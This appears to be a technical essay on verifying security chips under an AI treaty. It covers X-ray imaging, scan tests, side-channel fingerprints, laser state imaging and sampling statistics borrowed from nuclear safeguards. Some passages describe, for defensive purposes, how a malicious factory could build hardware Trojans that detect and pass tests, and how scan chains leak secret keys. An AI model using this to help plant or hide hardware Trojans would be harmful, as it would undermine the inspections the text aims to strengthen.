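The method became well known in 2017 through *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, which reported a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The samples came from chips of both known and unknown design. One sample, about 10 micrometres across, was a piece of an Intel processor, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*.

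*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips, Diaz and colleagues, 2024) improved the resolution to 4 nanometres. The team found that the X-ray beam was wobbling slightly and blurring the patterns. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, used these to track the beam, and added together only those taken with the beam in the same place. They imaged the inside of a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process.

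Calling these two results "non-destructive" is misleading. The X-rays left the sample intact, but the researchers first had to cut it out of a chip. For the 2024 result, they used an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. For an inspector who wants to use the chip afterwards, this is no better than delayering.

### From a fragment to a whole chip

Researchers cut out such small pieces because chips are flat. When a flat object turns edge-on to the beam, the X-rays have to travel through much more of it. If the chip's thickness is t and it is tilted by an angle α from facing the beam, the path through it is:

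t / cos α

At 60 degrees the path is twice the thickness, and at 80 degrees nearly six times. An image made without the steepest angles has gaps and distortions.

Laminography avoids this problem by tilting the axis on which the chip turns. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that holds the axis at 61 degrees to the beam, so the beam's path through the chip stays at about twice the chip's thickness. The scan still misses some directions, so the image is not equally sharp in depth, but it doesn't require cutting out a sample. The machine can reach any point in an area 12 millimetres square, which is enough for a security chip.

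In the first demonstration, in 2019, the researchers imaged a chip from a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres and compared the result with its layout file. This is close to what a treaty inspector would want, because the image includes the wiring that infrared light misses. But the detailed image covered a square only about 49 micrometres on a side, and covering one square millimetre would take about 400 such squares.

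Thickness is another obstacle. The X-rays in that machine can penetrate up to about 100 micrometres, depending on the material, but a finished die is often two or three times as thick. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*, used more energetic X-rays to see circuits through 300 micrometres of silicon. Scratches on the back of the silicon left stripes in the images, which polishing removed. However, the images were flat projections, with all eight wiring layers on top of one another. The researchers also based their claim to resolve details smaller than 20 nanometres partly on a memory chip whose upper layers they had ground away.

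*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) reported scans of a circuit 2 millimetres square and 0.2 millimetres thick, made with an instrument that uses X-ray lenses instead of ptychography to form images. This shows that a small chip of normal thickness can fit into such a machine, though the published scans cover only selected areas.

### Centuries per square millimetre

Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the 2024 picture took 40 hours of data collection. Aidukas and colleagues report a speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, a cubic micrometre contains 15.6 million of them and takes about 19 minutes to image. At that rate, the machine covers roughly 130 cubic micrometres in 40 hours.

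The transistors and wiring of a chip might be 8 micrometres deep, so one square millimetre would contain 8 million cubic micrometres. At the 2024 speed, scanning it would take about 280 years. The researchers hope that an upgrade to their X-ray source will cut the 40 hours to one, in which case scanning the square millimetre would take seven years.

Chips made with older processes don't need such fine detail. The number of X-rays needed to image a given volume is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the size of the detail, as *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains. Imaging at 20 nanometres instead of 4 therefore reduces the number by a factor of 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625. If scanning time fell by the same factor, a square millimetre would take about five and a half months at the 2024 speed and four days after the upgrade. These are best-case times,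 since the machine also needs time to move the chip between exposures, but they suggest that X-rays could become a serious alternative to delayering for these chips. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, say that the method is currently too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale, and they are working on faster scans that use the regular, layered structure of chips.

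All the ptychography results above came from synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators the size of a large building. Few countries have one. A chip would have to travel to a synchrotron and back, and Huang points out that someone could swap it on the way. Two states would need to guard the shipment as well as supervise the scan.

Laboratory instruments would avoid the journey, but they produce far fewer X-rays. A smaller source gives a sharper picture, but its output falls at least as fast as the square of its size. Together with the fourth-power rule, this means that halving the size of the finest detail makes a scan at least 64 times as long. Some laboratories generate X-rays with an electron microscope's beam, as in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits*. Work on faster laboratory scans continues, for example in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*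 (2026).

### Would the chip still work?

Silicon and metal keep their shape well under X-rays, which is why the images are so sharp. But the radiation can still stop a chip from working, because it leaves electric charge trapped in the thin insulating layers of the transistors. Deng and colleagues expect chips to remain fit for electrical testing after a scan because an unthinned chip is sturdy and sheds heat well. That reasoning doesn't address trapped charge, and they report no test of a chip after exposure.

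Their figures allow a rough estimate of the dose. They used 2,600 X-ray photons per square nanometre, or 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> per square centimetre. Each photon carried 1.6 × 10<sup>-15</sup> joules, and silicon's absorption coefficient at that energy is about 33 square centimetres per gram. The dose is the product of the three:

2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>-15</sup> × 33 ≈ 14,000 joules per gram

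The absorbed dose is 14 million grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram). If the beam passed through the bulk of the silicon first, the transistors received about 2 million. Ordinary commercial chips often begin to fail somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand grays. Radiation damages a chip less when it is switched off, and some modern transistors are resistant, but the scan's dose is still far above the level at which ordinary chips fail. Coarser images would need a much smaller dose, and Aidukas and colleagues hope that their new scanning methods will also reduce it.

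Somebody could settle the question by testing a few dozen working chips before and after scanning them. Until then, an inspector should assume that a chip scanned at this resolution is no longer fit for use. X-rays would still have an advantage over delayering for sample chips, because the sample stays in one piece. One state could scan it and then hand it to the other state to repeat the measurement.

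## What do electrical tests add?

An infrared photograph doesn't show a chip's upper wiring, and X-rays sharp enough to show it may ruin the chip. Electrical tests can check that wiring on every chip in a lot, within seconds and without damage. But the suspect chip itself produces the results, and a malicious factory can build a chip to pass.

### A scan test of the access check

A scan chain lets a tester reach registers deep inside a chip through a few pins. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues, 2024) explains that each flip-flop in the chain has a small switch in front of it. Normally the switch passes on the result of the chip's logic. When the tester turns on a signal called scan enable, the switch passes on the previous flip-flop's value instead, so the flip-flops form one long queue.

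Suppose four flip-flops hold the inputs of the access-check circuit and a fifth stores its output, *allow*. The test has three steps:

1. The tester turns on scan enable and shifts in a pattern, one bit per clock tick. Here *user* and *reserved* are 1, and *write* and *fixed* are 0.
2. The tester turns off scan enable for one tick. The circuit works out its answer, and the fifth flip-flop stores it.
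3. The tester turns scan enable back on and shifts the answer out, usually while the next pattern shifts in.

A single test pattern can expose a change that pictures taken from the back of the chip would not show. If an attacker has cut the *user* wire and tied that input to 0, the test output is 1 instead of the correct 0.

Scan tests are good at finding accidental defects because such defects tend to have simple effects. A broken wire or a short circuit often leaves a signal stuck at 0 or 1. Four patterns are enough to find any one stuck input in the access check:

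| user | reserved | write | fixed | Correct answer | Faults that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *user* or *reserved* stuck at 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | *user* or *write* stuck at 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *reserved* or *fixed* stuck at 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *write* or *fixed* stuck at 0 |

Software can generate such patterns from the netlist, and the tests are fast. If a chip has 100,000 flip-flops in one chain, shifting in 10,000 patterns at 50 million bits per second takes 20 seconds. Most modern chips have many shorter chains loaded in parallel, which reduces the time further.

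These tests can also catch gate swaps that are hard to see with an electron microscope. Nearly all the look-alike gates that Dorschel and colleagues found were logical opposites, so swapping one for the other is easy to detect electrically. Their sabotaged privilege check in Ibex was always true, so to a tester it would look like an ordinary signal stuck at 1.

Subtler changes can pass the tests. If an attacker replaces the OR gate in the access check with an XOR gate, the answer changes only when all four inputs are 1. That pattern is not in the table, so the altered circuit passes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* warns more generally that test patterns may be less effective against Trojans because engineers choose them to find particular kinds of defect.

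### When the attacker knows the questions

Some chips test themselves each time they start. A generator on the chip produces a fixed series of random-looking test patterns, and another circuit condenses the responses into a signature, typically 32 bits. The chip passes if the signature matches a stored value. An altered circuit has only about a one-in-four-billion chance of matching by accident, but an attacker who knows the patterns could design an alteration that still produces the right signature.

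Becker and colleagues' doping attack, which changes no visible shapes, exploited this in a random number generator. The generator computes its output from a secret 128-bit key and a 128-bit seed. The attack sets the whole key and all but 32 bits of the seed to constants. The output still passes statistical tests for randomness, but the attacker has only about four billion possibilities to try. To pass the self-test too, the attacker simulates different constants until some produce the correct signature, which takes a few billion attempts.

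*Two Countermeasures* proposes deriving the patterns from a key that the owner programs into the chip after manufacture. The factory then can't search for a matching signature in advance. Two states could apply the same principle to scan tests if each chose its own patterns after the chips arrived.

### Chips built to pass

Secret patterns don't help if the chip contains logic that detects a test. The scan enable wire makes this easy, because it switches on whenever a test begins. An attacker could leave the access check intact and add a few gates that force *allow* to 1 after a secret sequence of inputs, except during a test, so the chip would produce the correct output for every test pattern. The attacker would also need a flip-flop or two to record that a test is under way, because scan enable is off for a tick or two while the circuit computes its output.

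On bunniestudios, Huang describes the problem as the circularity of trusting a circuit to test itself. His answer is that logic for cheating takes up space, and an infrared photograph limits how much of it there can be. Let U be the largest amount of extra logic that the photograph could miss, and L the smallest amount that could fake the test. The combination works if:

L > U

On a 130-nanometre chip, an inspector can distinguish individual gates, so U is very small. Huang thinks a simple scan test of the wiring may be enough for such a chip. Attackers might still try to use the chip's spare gates, but designers can connect those gates to the scan chain so that using one changes the test result.

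At 22 nanometres, a photograph could miss a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, more than enough for the cheat described above. Huang therefore suggests making the test harder to fake by splitting the scan chain into segments and feeding them patterns that an attacker can't predict from one another. This is meant to raise L to dozens of gates, though L might have to be in the hundreds for the most advanced processes.

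Huang's 2023 paper suggests another approach, a checksum that mixes data left over from normal operation with data from the test. A Trojan that had altered the chip's data would need to keep a record of the correct data, which would grow with the amount of data in the checksum. Assuming that each recorded bit would require a flip-flop and a handful of gates, Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough to reveal the Trojan at 28 nanometres, because the added cells would visibly disturb several square micrometres of the image. Running the test at high speed would also help. Signals take time to cross a chip, so the attacker would have to put the extra logic close to the circuit it imitates instead of scattering it.

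The two limits don't yet meet at 22 nanometres. A flip-flop takes up about as much space as five simple gates, so a couple of dozen flip-flops equal more than a hundred gates, and a test that takes only "dozens" of gates to fake isn't demanding enough. The estimate of a few bits at 28 nanometres also looks optimistic compared with the later photograph. More fundamentally, unpredictable patterns would not expose the altered access check, because its original gates remain in place and respond correctly to any pattern. The mixed checksum would not expose it before the secret sequence arrived either, because the chip's data would be correct until then.

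Huang acknowledges that the method is probabilistic. He has no formal proof of how much logic an attacker could hide from a given scan test, though he would like one so that designers could make their tests demanding enough. Without it, the case for combining the two methods is good for chips made at 130 nanometres but still speculative for those made at 22 nanometres.

### Fingerprints from power and timing

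Besides checking a chip's outputs, inspectors can measure the physical side effects of its activity. Extra gates draw a little power even when they do nothing useful. Connecting one to an existing wire slows the signals on that wire, and a tester can detect this by raising the clock speed until the circuit fails. Switching currents also produce electromagnetic emissions. Together, these measurements form a fingerprint that inspectors compare with those of golden chips.

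The main obstacle is that small variations in manufacturing make some chips run faster or use more power than others of the same design. Suppose the power consumption of Trojan-free chips has a standard deviation of 2%, and a Trojan adds 0.02%. Repeating the measurement reduces the instrument's noise, but the variation between chips is still a hundred times larger than the Trojan's effect.

Detection also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. If inspectors set it so that only one Trojan-free chip in a thousand causes a false alarm, and the readings follow a bell curve, they will catch about 97% of Trojans that shift the reading by five standard deviations but only about 2% of those that shift it by one. Measuring each region of the chip separately can help, because a slow chip tends to be slow everywhere, whereas a Trojan mostly affects the circuitry around it.

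*Two Countermeasures* puts the smallest Trojan that these methods typically detect at between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the size of the original design. On a chip with a million gates, that is 100 to 1,000 gates. The gate exchanges in Ibex would be far too small for these methods to detect.

Fingerprints are more useful when combined with delayering. Inspectors first measure every chip in the lot while it runs the same program. They then choose some at random, take them apart and compare them with the golden layout. If those chips are sound, inspectors can use their earlier measurements as a baseline and look for outliers among the rest. Delayering can reveal a mask-level change that all the chips share, and the fingerprints can reveal a substituted chip that was not in the sample. Inspectors must choose the sample after taking the measurements, so that nobody can prepare the chosen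 chips specially.

Some researchers try to do without golden chips. *LASCA* trains a neural network to relate the timing predicted by the design software to the timing measured on the chip. It detected close to 90% of Trojans in simulation. Ghimire, Alkurdi and Rahman (2024) report 93% accuracy with a method that needs no labelled examples. At that accuracy, testing 1,000 chips would produce about 70 wrong verdicts. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most electromagnetic methods still need golden reference data or labelled examples, which ordinary buyers seldom have. Two states with a golden layout and spare chips could produce their own.

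### Perfect scores in small tests

A dormant Trojan hardly switches, so it produces little power consumption or radiation of its own. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) instead sent a radio signal at the chip and analysed the reflection. The reflection depends on which transistors are on, not only on the brief currents that flow when they switch.

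They tested the method on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture, so they could add Trojans from a public benchmark collection without making new chips. They trained the system on one board and tested it on nine others, so the test included real differences between chips. The system detected the dormant Trojans in every measurement of an altered circuit and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. It also did much better than ordinary electromagnetic measurements.

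Even with no false alarms on the only nine boards tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 28%. Detection depended largely on the size of the Trojan's trigger, and a gate built from an FPGA's configurable blocks is larger than one in a custom chip. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that a golden chip was available.

Some electrical tests use sensors built into the chip, such as ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose output flips between 0 and 1 at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. Extra logic nearby can disturb the voltage and change the speed. Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, built a network of these sensors into a 90-nanometre custom chip. Pintur (2025), in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, studied such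 networks on a 28-nanometre process and developed a statistical test to separate Trojans from normal variation. The test classified every clean and altered device correctly, but it was tried with only one benchmark Trojan. Pintur also fed random inputs to a circuit while measuring its power consumption. This could reveal an active Trojan, but random inputs were an impractical way to find a rare trigger.

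The designer has to include ring oscillators from the start, and the factory could tamper with them. External power measurements avoid both problems. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose screening microcontrollers (small, self-contained computer chips) with these measurements before any expensive inspection. A neural network learns the normal pattern of power consumption from known-good devices alone, and devices that deviate from it go into quarantine or to a laboratory. Ageing also changes a chip's electrical behaviour, so a flagged chip may just be old.

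Side-channel methods suit this kind of screening. A suspicious fingerprint is a good reason to take a chip apart, but a normal one doesn't rule out a small Trojan. Fingerprints are also poor at showing where a change is, as *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) points out, so the laboratory may have to search the whole chip.

### Reading a stopped chip with a laser

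Laser logic state imaging shows which transistors in an intact chip are switched on. The inspector stops the clock, so that every signal holds its value, and makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a steady rate. An infrared laser then scans the chip through its back. The changing voltage alters the reflection from each transistor by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off. Even a dormant Trojan's transistors respond, so the inspector doesn't have to find the trigger.

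Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, tried this on three FPGAs, two made with 28-nanometre processes and one with a 20-nanometre process. They varied the supply of about 1 volt by 0.15 to 0.2 volts, roughly 80,000 times a second. Subtracting one image from another revealed changes in the wiring and in the settings of a single logic element. They then planted two benchmark Trojans in one of the 28-nanometre chips, one that added six logic gates and another that included a counter with 15 states. Both Trojans showed up clearly, while two images of the unaltered design showed no clear differences.

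The laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, much larger than a transistor. The method still worked because the laser moved in steps of a few nanometres, so neighbouring pixels captured different mixtures of the same transistors. A silicon lens could improve the resolution to about 250 nanometres.

The experiment had no blind test and produced no detection rate. Krachenfels and colleagues also didn't test a custom chip, though they expect the method to work on one if the image is compared with the layout file. They think it could also reveal doping changes and the capacitor in an A2 Trojan. Parvin, Goli and Sill Torres (2023) have since developed an analytical version for Trojans hidden in the layout of a processor core designed for a commercial 28-nanometre process.

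A change confined to the metal layers shows up only if it affects the reflected light. To detect the cut *user* wire in the access check, the inspector would have to stop the chip while *user* was 1. The gate would then receive a 0 instead of a 1, which would put its transistors in the wrong state. If *user* was 0, everything would look normal.

The circuit board also needs some preparation. Krachenfels and colleagues had to remove the larger capacitors that keep the supply voltage steady. They suggest fitting switches so that an inspector can disconnect the capacitors temporarily. Scanning is also slow, and their scans took up to 5 milliseconds per pixel. Even at 3.3 milliseconds, with pixels a quarter of a micrometre wide, one square millimetre would take about 15 hours. The method is therefore better suited to examining a suspicious region than to checking every chip in a lot.

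### Test access and secret keys

Any feature that lets an inspector read a chip's registers may also let an attacker read them. In a typical scan attack, the attacker runs the chip normally until it loads a secret key, then switches it to test mode and shifts the key out. Researchers have broken implementations of several standard ciphers this way.

Most security chips therefore restrict test access before they reach the customer. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, disables the test functions in its production state, according to its *Device Life Cycle*. The owner can re-enable them with a special token, but the hardware first erases the owner's stored data and code. A chip in a final state called PROD_END can't be reopened this way. Caliptra, another open design, also has no such test access in its normal production states, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem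 Provisioning Guide*.

Huang suggests letting users run the scan tests themselves and then permanently disable the scan chain by blowing a fuse on the chip. Two countries could do this under joint supervision, before anyone loads a key. Neither could repeat the test later if it suspected that someone had swapped the chip. OpenTitan's reopenable state would allow another check, but the stored data would be lost, and the countries would have to agree on who held the token.

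Blowing the fuse doesn't protect against every attack. Kiyan and colleagues used a scan chain to locate a chip's registers, and then read data from them with a laser while the chip ran normally. With a published layout, an attacker would already know where the registers were. A designer can add sensors that detect a stopped clock or a fluctuating supply voltage, the two conditions that laser logic state imaging needs. But if those sensors shut the chip down, an honest inspector couldn't use the method either, so the inspection would have to happen before anyone switched the sensors on.

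## How many chips must be destroyed to vouch for the rest?

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can use it on only part of a lot and have to infer the condition of the rest. The reliability of that inference depends mainly on how many chips the attacker has altered.

### The chance of drawing only sound chips

Suppose a lot contains ten chips, two of them altered, and inspectors pick three at random to dissect. The first is sound with a chance of 8 in 10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are sound, and so on. The chance that all three are sound is:

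(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) ≈ 0.47

The inspectors therefore have a 53% chance of picking at least one altered chip. For a lot of N chips, of which K are altered, the chance that a random sample of n contains no altered chip is:

P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator is the number of samples with only sound chips, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples.

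In a batch of 1,000 chips with ten altered, inspectors must destroy 258 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If only one chip is altered, they must destroy 950 for the same chance. A mask-level change is in all 1,000 chips, so destroying one is enough.

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, did the same calculation for a 99% chance of detection. With 50 altered chips in 100,000, they found that inspectors must destroy 8% of the lot. With five in 10,000, which is the same proportion, the figure rises to 58%. (The formula gives slightly more, about 9% and 60%.)

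The number of altered chips matters as well as the percentage. To detect alteration in 1% of chips with 95% confidence, inspectors must destroy about 300 chips, even if the lot contains a million. But if the attacker needs only ten altered chips, inspectors must destroy about a quarter of the lot, whatever its size, to find at least one with the same confidence.

The 95% is the chance that a lot with ten altered chips would fail the test, not the chance that a passing lot is clean. A lot with three altered chips would pass the same test about 41% of the time.

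Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges a sampling plan by its chance of finding at least one defective item, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The IAEA uses an approximation to the exact formula. A common approximation, N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/K</sup>), gives 259 chips for the example above, while the exact formula gives 258.

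### When the laboratory misses a change

Laboratories can also fail to notice an alteration in a chip they have dissected. Let s, the sensitivity, be the chance that they do notice. If the sample contains i altered chips and the misses are independent, all of them escape with a chance of (1 − s)<sup>i</sup>. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, weight this by the chance P(i) of drawing each possible number of altered items:

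P(i) = C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

P(miss) = the sum over i of P(i) × (1 − s)<sup>i</sup>

The table applies both formulas to a lot of 1,000 chips and shows how many the inspectors must destroy for 95% confidence.

| Altered chips in the lot | Laboratory notices every change | Laboratory notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | impossible |
| 5 | 450 | 902 |
| 10 | 258 | 517 |
| 50 | 57 | about 115 |
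| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

If dissection detects only half of the altered chips examined, the laboratory needs roughly twice as large a sample. If the lot contains fewer than five altered chips, the laboratory can't reach 95% confidence even by dissecting the whole lot, because it might miss all of them. A mask-level change, however, appears in every chip. The chance of missing it on five chips in a row is 1 in 32, so dissecting five chips gives about 97% confidence.

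All of this assumes that misses are random, as Bevill and colleagues state for their own formula. Dust that hides a cell on one chip is unlikely to hide the same cell on the next. But if the attacker has swapped two gates that look alike under the microscope, the laboratory will miss the swap on every chip.

A reported sensitivity of 50% can therefore mean two different things. If each change has an even chance of going undetected on each chip, inspecting five chips will expose it 97% of the time. If half of all changes are always visible and the other half never are, inspecting either five chips or 500 will expose a change 50% of the time. An attacker who knows the method will choose an invisible change, which lowers the real figure towards zero. In that case the inspectors need a different method, such as an electrical test, rather than more chips.

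### A weak check on every chip

Destroying 258 chips out of 1,000 gives each altered chip about a 26% chance of exposure. A non-destructive check that recognises an altered chip 26% of the time would do just as well if inspectors applied it to the whole lot, and it would leave every chip intact. If the lot contained ten altered chips, a check that recognises an altered chip half the time would expose at least one of them with 99.9% probability. It would also detect a lone altered chip half the time, whereas inspectors would have to destroy 500 chips to achieve the same rate by dissection.

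Dissection therefore works well against mask-level changes but poorly against a few substituted chips. Detecting those requires an infrared photograph or electrical fingerprint of every chip.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that non-destructive methods are needed when only a small number of chips have been altered. They propose building the check into the chip. One circuit predicts a few check bits from the inputs to a block of logic, and another calculates the same bits from the block's outputs. If the results differ, the chip raises an alarm. After manufacture, the owner programs the code that determines the check bits, so the factory can't design a Trojan to pass the check.

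On a general-purpose processor, the scheme detected between 87.5% and 99.6% of Trojans whose makers had no detailed knowledge of the design. The extra circuitry increased the chip's area by 114% to 165%. For a circuit that does one fixed calculation, a Fourier transform, the increase was only 7.4%. The scheme monitors the chip during use, so it can catch a Trojan that activates years later. But it doesn't target Trojans that leak secrets without changing the chip's outputs, for example through a hidden radio.

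### Standards for accidental defects

Manufacturers have judged lots by random samples for about a century. In acceptance sampling, buyer and seller agree on an acceptable defect rate and a higher, unacceptable one. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives equations for the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defective items the sample may contain. The plan has to balance the risk that the buyer will reject an acceptable lot (the producer's risk) against the risk that the buyer will accept a bad one (the consumer's risk).

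A typical sampling plan for a lot of 1,000 chips, where 1% defects are acceptable, requires testing 80 and allows two failures. If ten of the chips contain a Trojan, the sample will include at least one of them 57% of the time, but the lot will still pass 96% of the time, even if the laboratory recognises every Trojan. Allowing a few failures is sensible for ordinary faults, because the buyer can replace a few bad chips cheaply, but a single confirmed case of deliberate alteration should be enough to reject the whole lot. Under that stricter rule, a lot with ten Trojans would still pass 43% of the time.

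Some standards also allow smaller samples when a supplier has a good record. ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022) provides two-stage sampling plans with low, middle and high levels of trust, where higher trust means a smaller sample. Past lots help predict accidental defects, because the defect rate usually stays fairly steady from one lot to the next. But a hostile factory can deliver unaltered lots until the samples shrink and then start altering chips. Two rival states should therefore use the lowest level of trust permanently, or calculate the sample size without giving credit for past lots.

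How inspectors pick the items matters too. *ISPM No. 31*, an international standard for sampling shipments for plant pests, uses the formula above for small lots. It classes convenience sampling (taking whatever is easy to reach) and haphazard sampling (taking whatever seems random) as non-statistical. A haphazard sample may be adequate for finding insects, but a factory that knows which tray the inspector tends to open can fill that tray with sound chips.

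Standards for detecting counterfeit electronics are more relevant. AS6171, from the engineering society SAE, matches tests to the risk, from examining the markings to X-rays, electrical measurements and opening some of the parts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. It builds on a US government control under which organisations inspect components at random, on a schedule, or when something seems suspicious, such as a change of packaging or supplier.

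These tests are well suited to detecting the usual counterfeit, an old or inferior chip with new markings. A chip that a foundry has altered would be new and have the right markings and materials, so it would pass nearly all of the tests.

### Planning for the attacker's best choice

The IAEA already assumes an intelligent opponent in its calculations. Someone who wants to divert enough nuclear material for a bomb can empty a few containers or take a little from many. Inspectors will easily notice an empty container if they measure it, but they may not pick it. If the cheater takes a little from many containers, the sample will probably include some of them, but the missing amounts may be smaller than the measurement error. As Bevill and colleagues explain, the agency works out the chance of detection for a range of possibilities and reports the lowest.

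They also show that a cheater can exploit the gaps between separate sampling plans. Their example is a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant with three groups of uranium cylinders. The cheater does best by taking about a fifth of the required amount from one group and four fifths from another, which gives the inspectors an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft. Chip inspectors who sample some lots lightly should likewise expect an attacker to choose those lots.

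Before applying the formula to chips, two states would have to agree on K, the number of altered chips that would matter. Suppose 100,000 security chips each guard one AI processor, and cheating on the treaty is worthwhile only with at least 5,000 processors. Dissecting 59 chips would then give 95% confidence, if the laboratory notices every change. If a single chip could unlock an entire data centre, K would be 1 and the inspectors would have to destroy nearly all of the chips. Treaty designers can therefore make sampling much more useful by limiting how much any one chip controls.

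### Who draws, and when

The formula is valid only if every chip is equally likely to be sampled and nobody can react to the choice. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after production ends. If they take chips from the first wafers, the factory can alter the later ones. Before the draw, the factory should give them a complete list of the chips in the lot, including each chip's original wafer and its position on that wafer.

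The side that distrusts the factory should control the draw. If both sides have doubts, each can draw its own sample, or they can make a joint draw that neither can steer. For a joint draw, each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, the sides reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and add them together. The sum seeds a public program that picks the chips. Exchanging hashes first prevents either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

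Knowing which wafer each chip came from can greatly reduce the sample needed. Suppose a lot of 1,000 comes from ten wafers of 100 chips, and the factory has made one whole wafer with altered masks. A simple random sample needs 29 chips to find an altered one with 95% confidence, but a sample of ten chips, one from each wafer, is certain to include one. This method can miss other substitutions. A lithography machine prints a wafer a small area at a time, so a factory could use the altered masks for only part of a wafer, and someone swapping finished chips can choose any position. The inspectors should therefore take one chip from every wafer and then draw more at random from the whole lot.

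The polishing machine will ruin some chips before the laboratory has photographed them. The inspectors learn nothing from these chips and must not count them towards the sample. The laboratory also can't restore a dissected chip if the factory's government disputes the result or accuses the inspectors of planting the evidence, so representatives of both sides should watch the dissection, and the inspectors should keep the remains of the chips.

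### Random selection in arms control

Weapons inspectors have a similar problem with their own instruments. A country that lets foreigners measure a warhead wants to be sure that the detector won't reveal secrets, so it insists on handling the detector last. The inspectors then can't be sure that their hosts haven't tampered with it. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a solution in which the host presents several identical copies of the detector. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle.

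If the host has tampered with five copies out of ten, the copy that goes home will expose the fraud half the time. The fraud succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a sound one, which has a chance of:

(5/10) × (5/9) ≈ 28%

No other number of altered copies gives the host a better chance of success. Random selection works better here than in a batch of chips because only one copy goes into use, whereas every chip that isn't destroyed does. An attacker may therefore benefit from any altered chip that escapes the sample.

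Two states could recover some of this advantage by also assigning the surviving chips to sites at random. If ten chips out of 1,000 are altered and five sites are especially important, the chance that at least one of those sites receives an altered chip is about 5%. The attacker would have to alter many more chips to be confident of reaching an important site, and the sample would then be more likely to include an altered chip.

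MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, warn against treating random selection as a panacea. It moves the examination to a better place and time, but the inspectors must know that neither copy has changed since the draw. The researchers say the host must guard the copy used for the measurement from the time the host approves it until the inspection. The inspectors must guard that copy from the draw until the inspection, and the other copy from the draw until it reaches their own laboratory. The two sides store any spares under joint seal. The researchers add that people often invoke random selection without understanding the practicalities, and that taking it to extremes can be cumbersome and expensive.

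The Los Alamos researchers recommend modules small enough for inspectors to carry home easily, but not so small that people lose track of them. A security chip is only a few millimetres wide, so it is easy to lose track of, and someone could swap one in seconds.

Seals and cameras may help less than they appear to. Johnston and Warner looked for weaknesses in security systems at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), they report that they often found measures, including in nuclear safeguards, that looked protective but would hardly hinder an adversary. Drawing the sample ceremonially in front of cameras, then leaving chips in an unguarded storeroom for a week, would be an example.

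### Recognising a chip later

A lapse in custody matters less if inspectors can recognise each chip. Several proposals for AI treaties depend on identifying chips this way. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, preferably at short notice, and the data centre has to produce them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the inspector first confirms that the chip is the one that was randomly selected, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold it.

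A serial number isn't enough to identify a chip, because anyone can print the same number on another chip or store it in that chip's memory. A better identifier uses the small, unavoidable manufacturing variations between chips. For instance, slight differences between a memory cell's transistors usually make it start with the same value, 0 or 1, each time it powers up. The pattern across many cells differs from chip to chip, and even the factory can't choose it. Engineers call a circuit that uses such variations a physical unclonable function.

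The pattern isn't perfectly stable, so inspectors must allow for some differences. Suppose they record 256 cells when the lot leaves the factory, and about 5% of the cells give a different value at a later reading. The same chip will then differ from the record in about 13 cells, and a different chip in about 128. If the inspectors accept up to 50 differences, confusing the two is practically impossible.

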